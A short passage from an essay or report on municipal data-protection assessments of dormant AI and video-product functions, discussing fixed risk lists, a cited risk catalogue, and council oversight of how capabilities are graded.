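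Fixed lists would reduce that discretion. In noyb's survey, 91% of respondents favoured a "blacklist" of prohibited processing and 83% a "whitelist" of standard activities. A regulator could similarly list dormant functions that always need a full study, such as face recognition in a video product. This would save each town from repeating the same argument, but the list would miss new functions. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) likewise recommend their catalogue of AI risks, in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, as a checklist that makes overlooking a risk less likely, but warn readers not to treat it as complete.

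They also argue that a provider's safety engineers and managers should not decide alone which risks are morally acceptable, because that depends on what society as a whole accepts. The same seems true of a town's assessor. The assessor can sort the capabilities, but the council should see the full list with a written reason for each grade. Any councillor or the data protection officer should be able to move a capability up, but moving one down should require a vote. If the town also publishes the list, a resident who knows that the police in the next city already use a function can point out that half a page is not enough for it.
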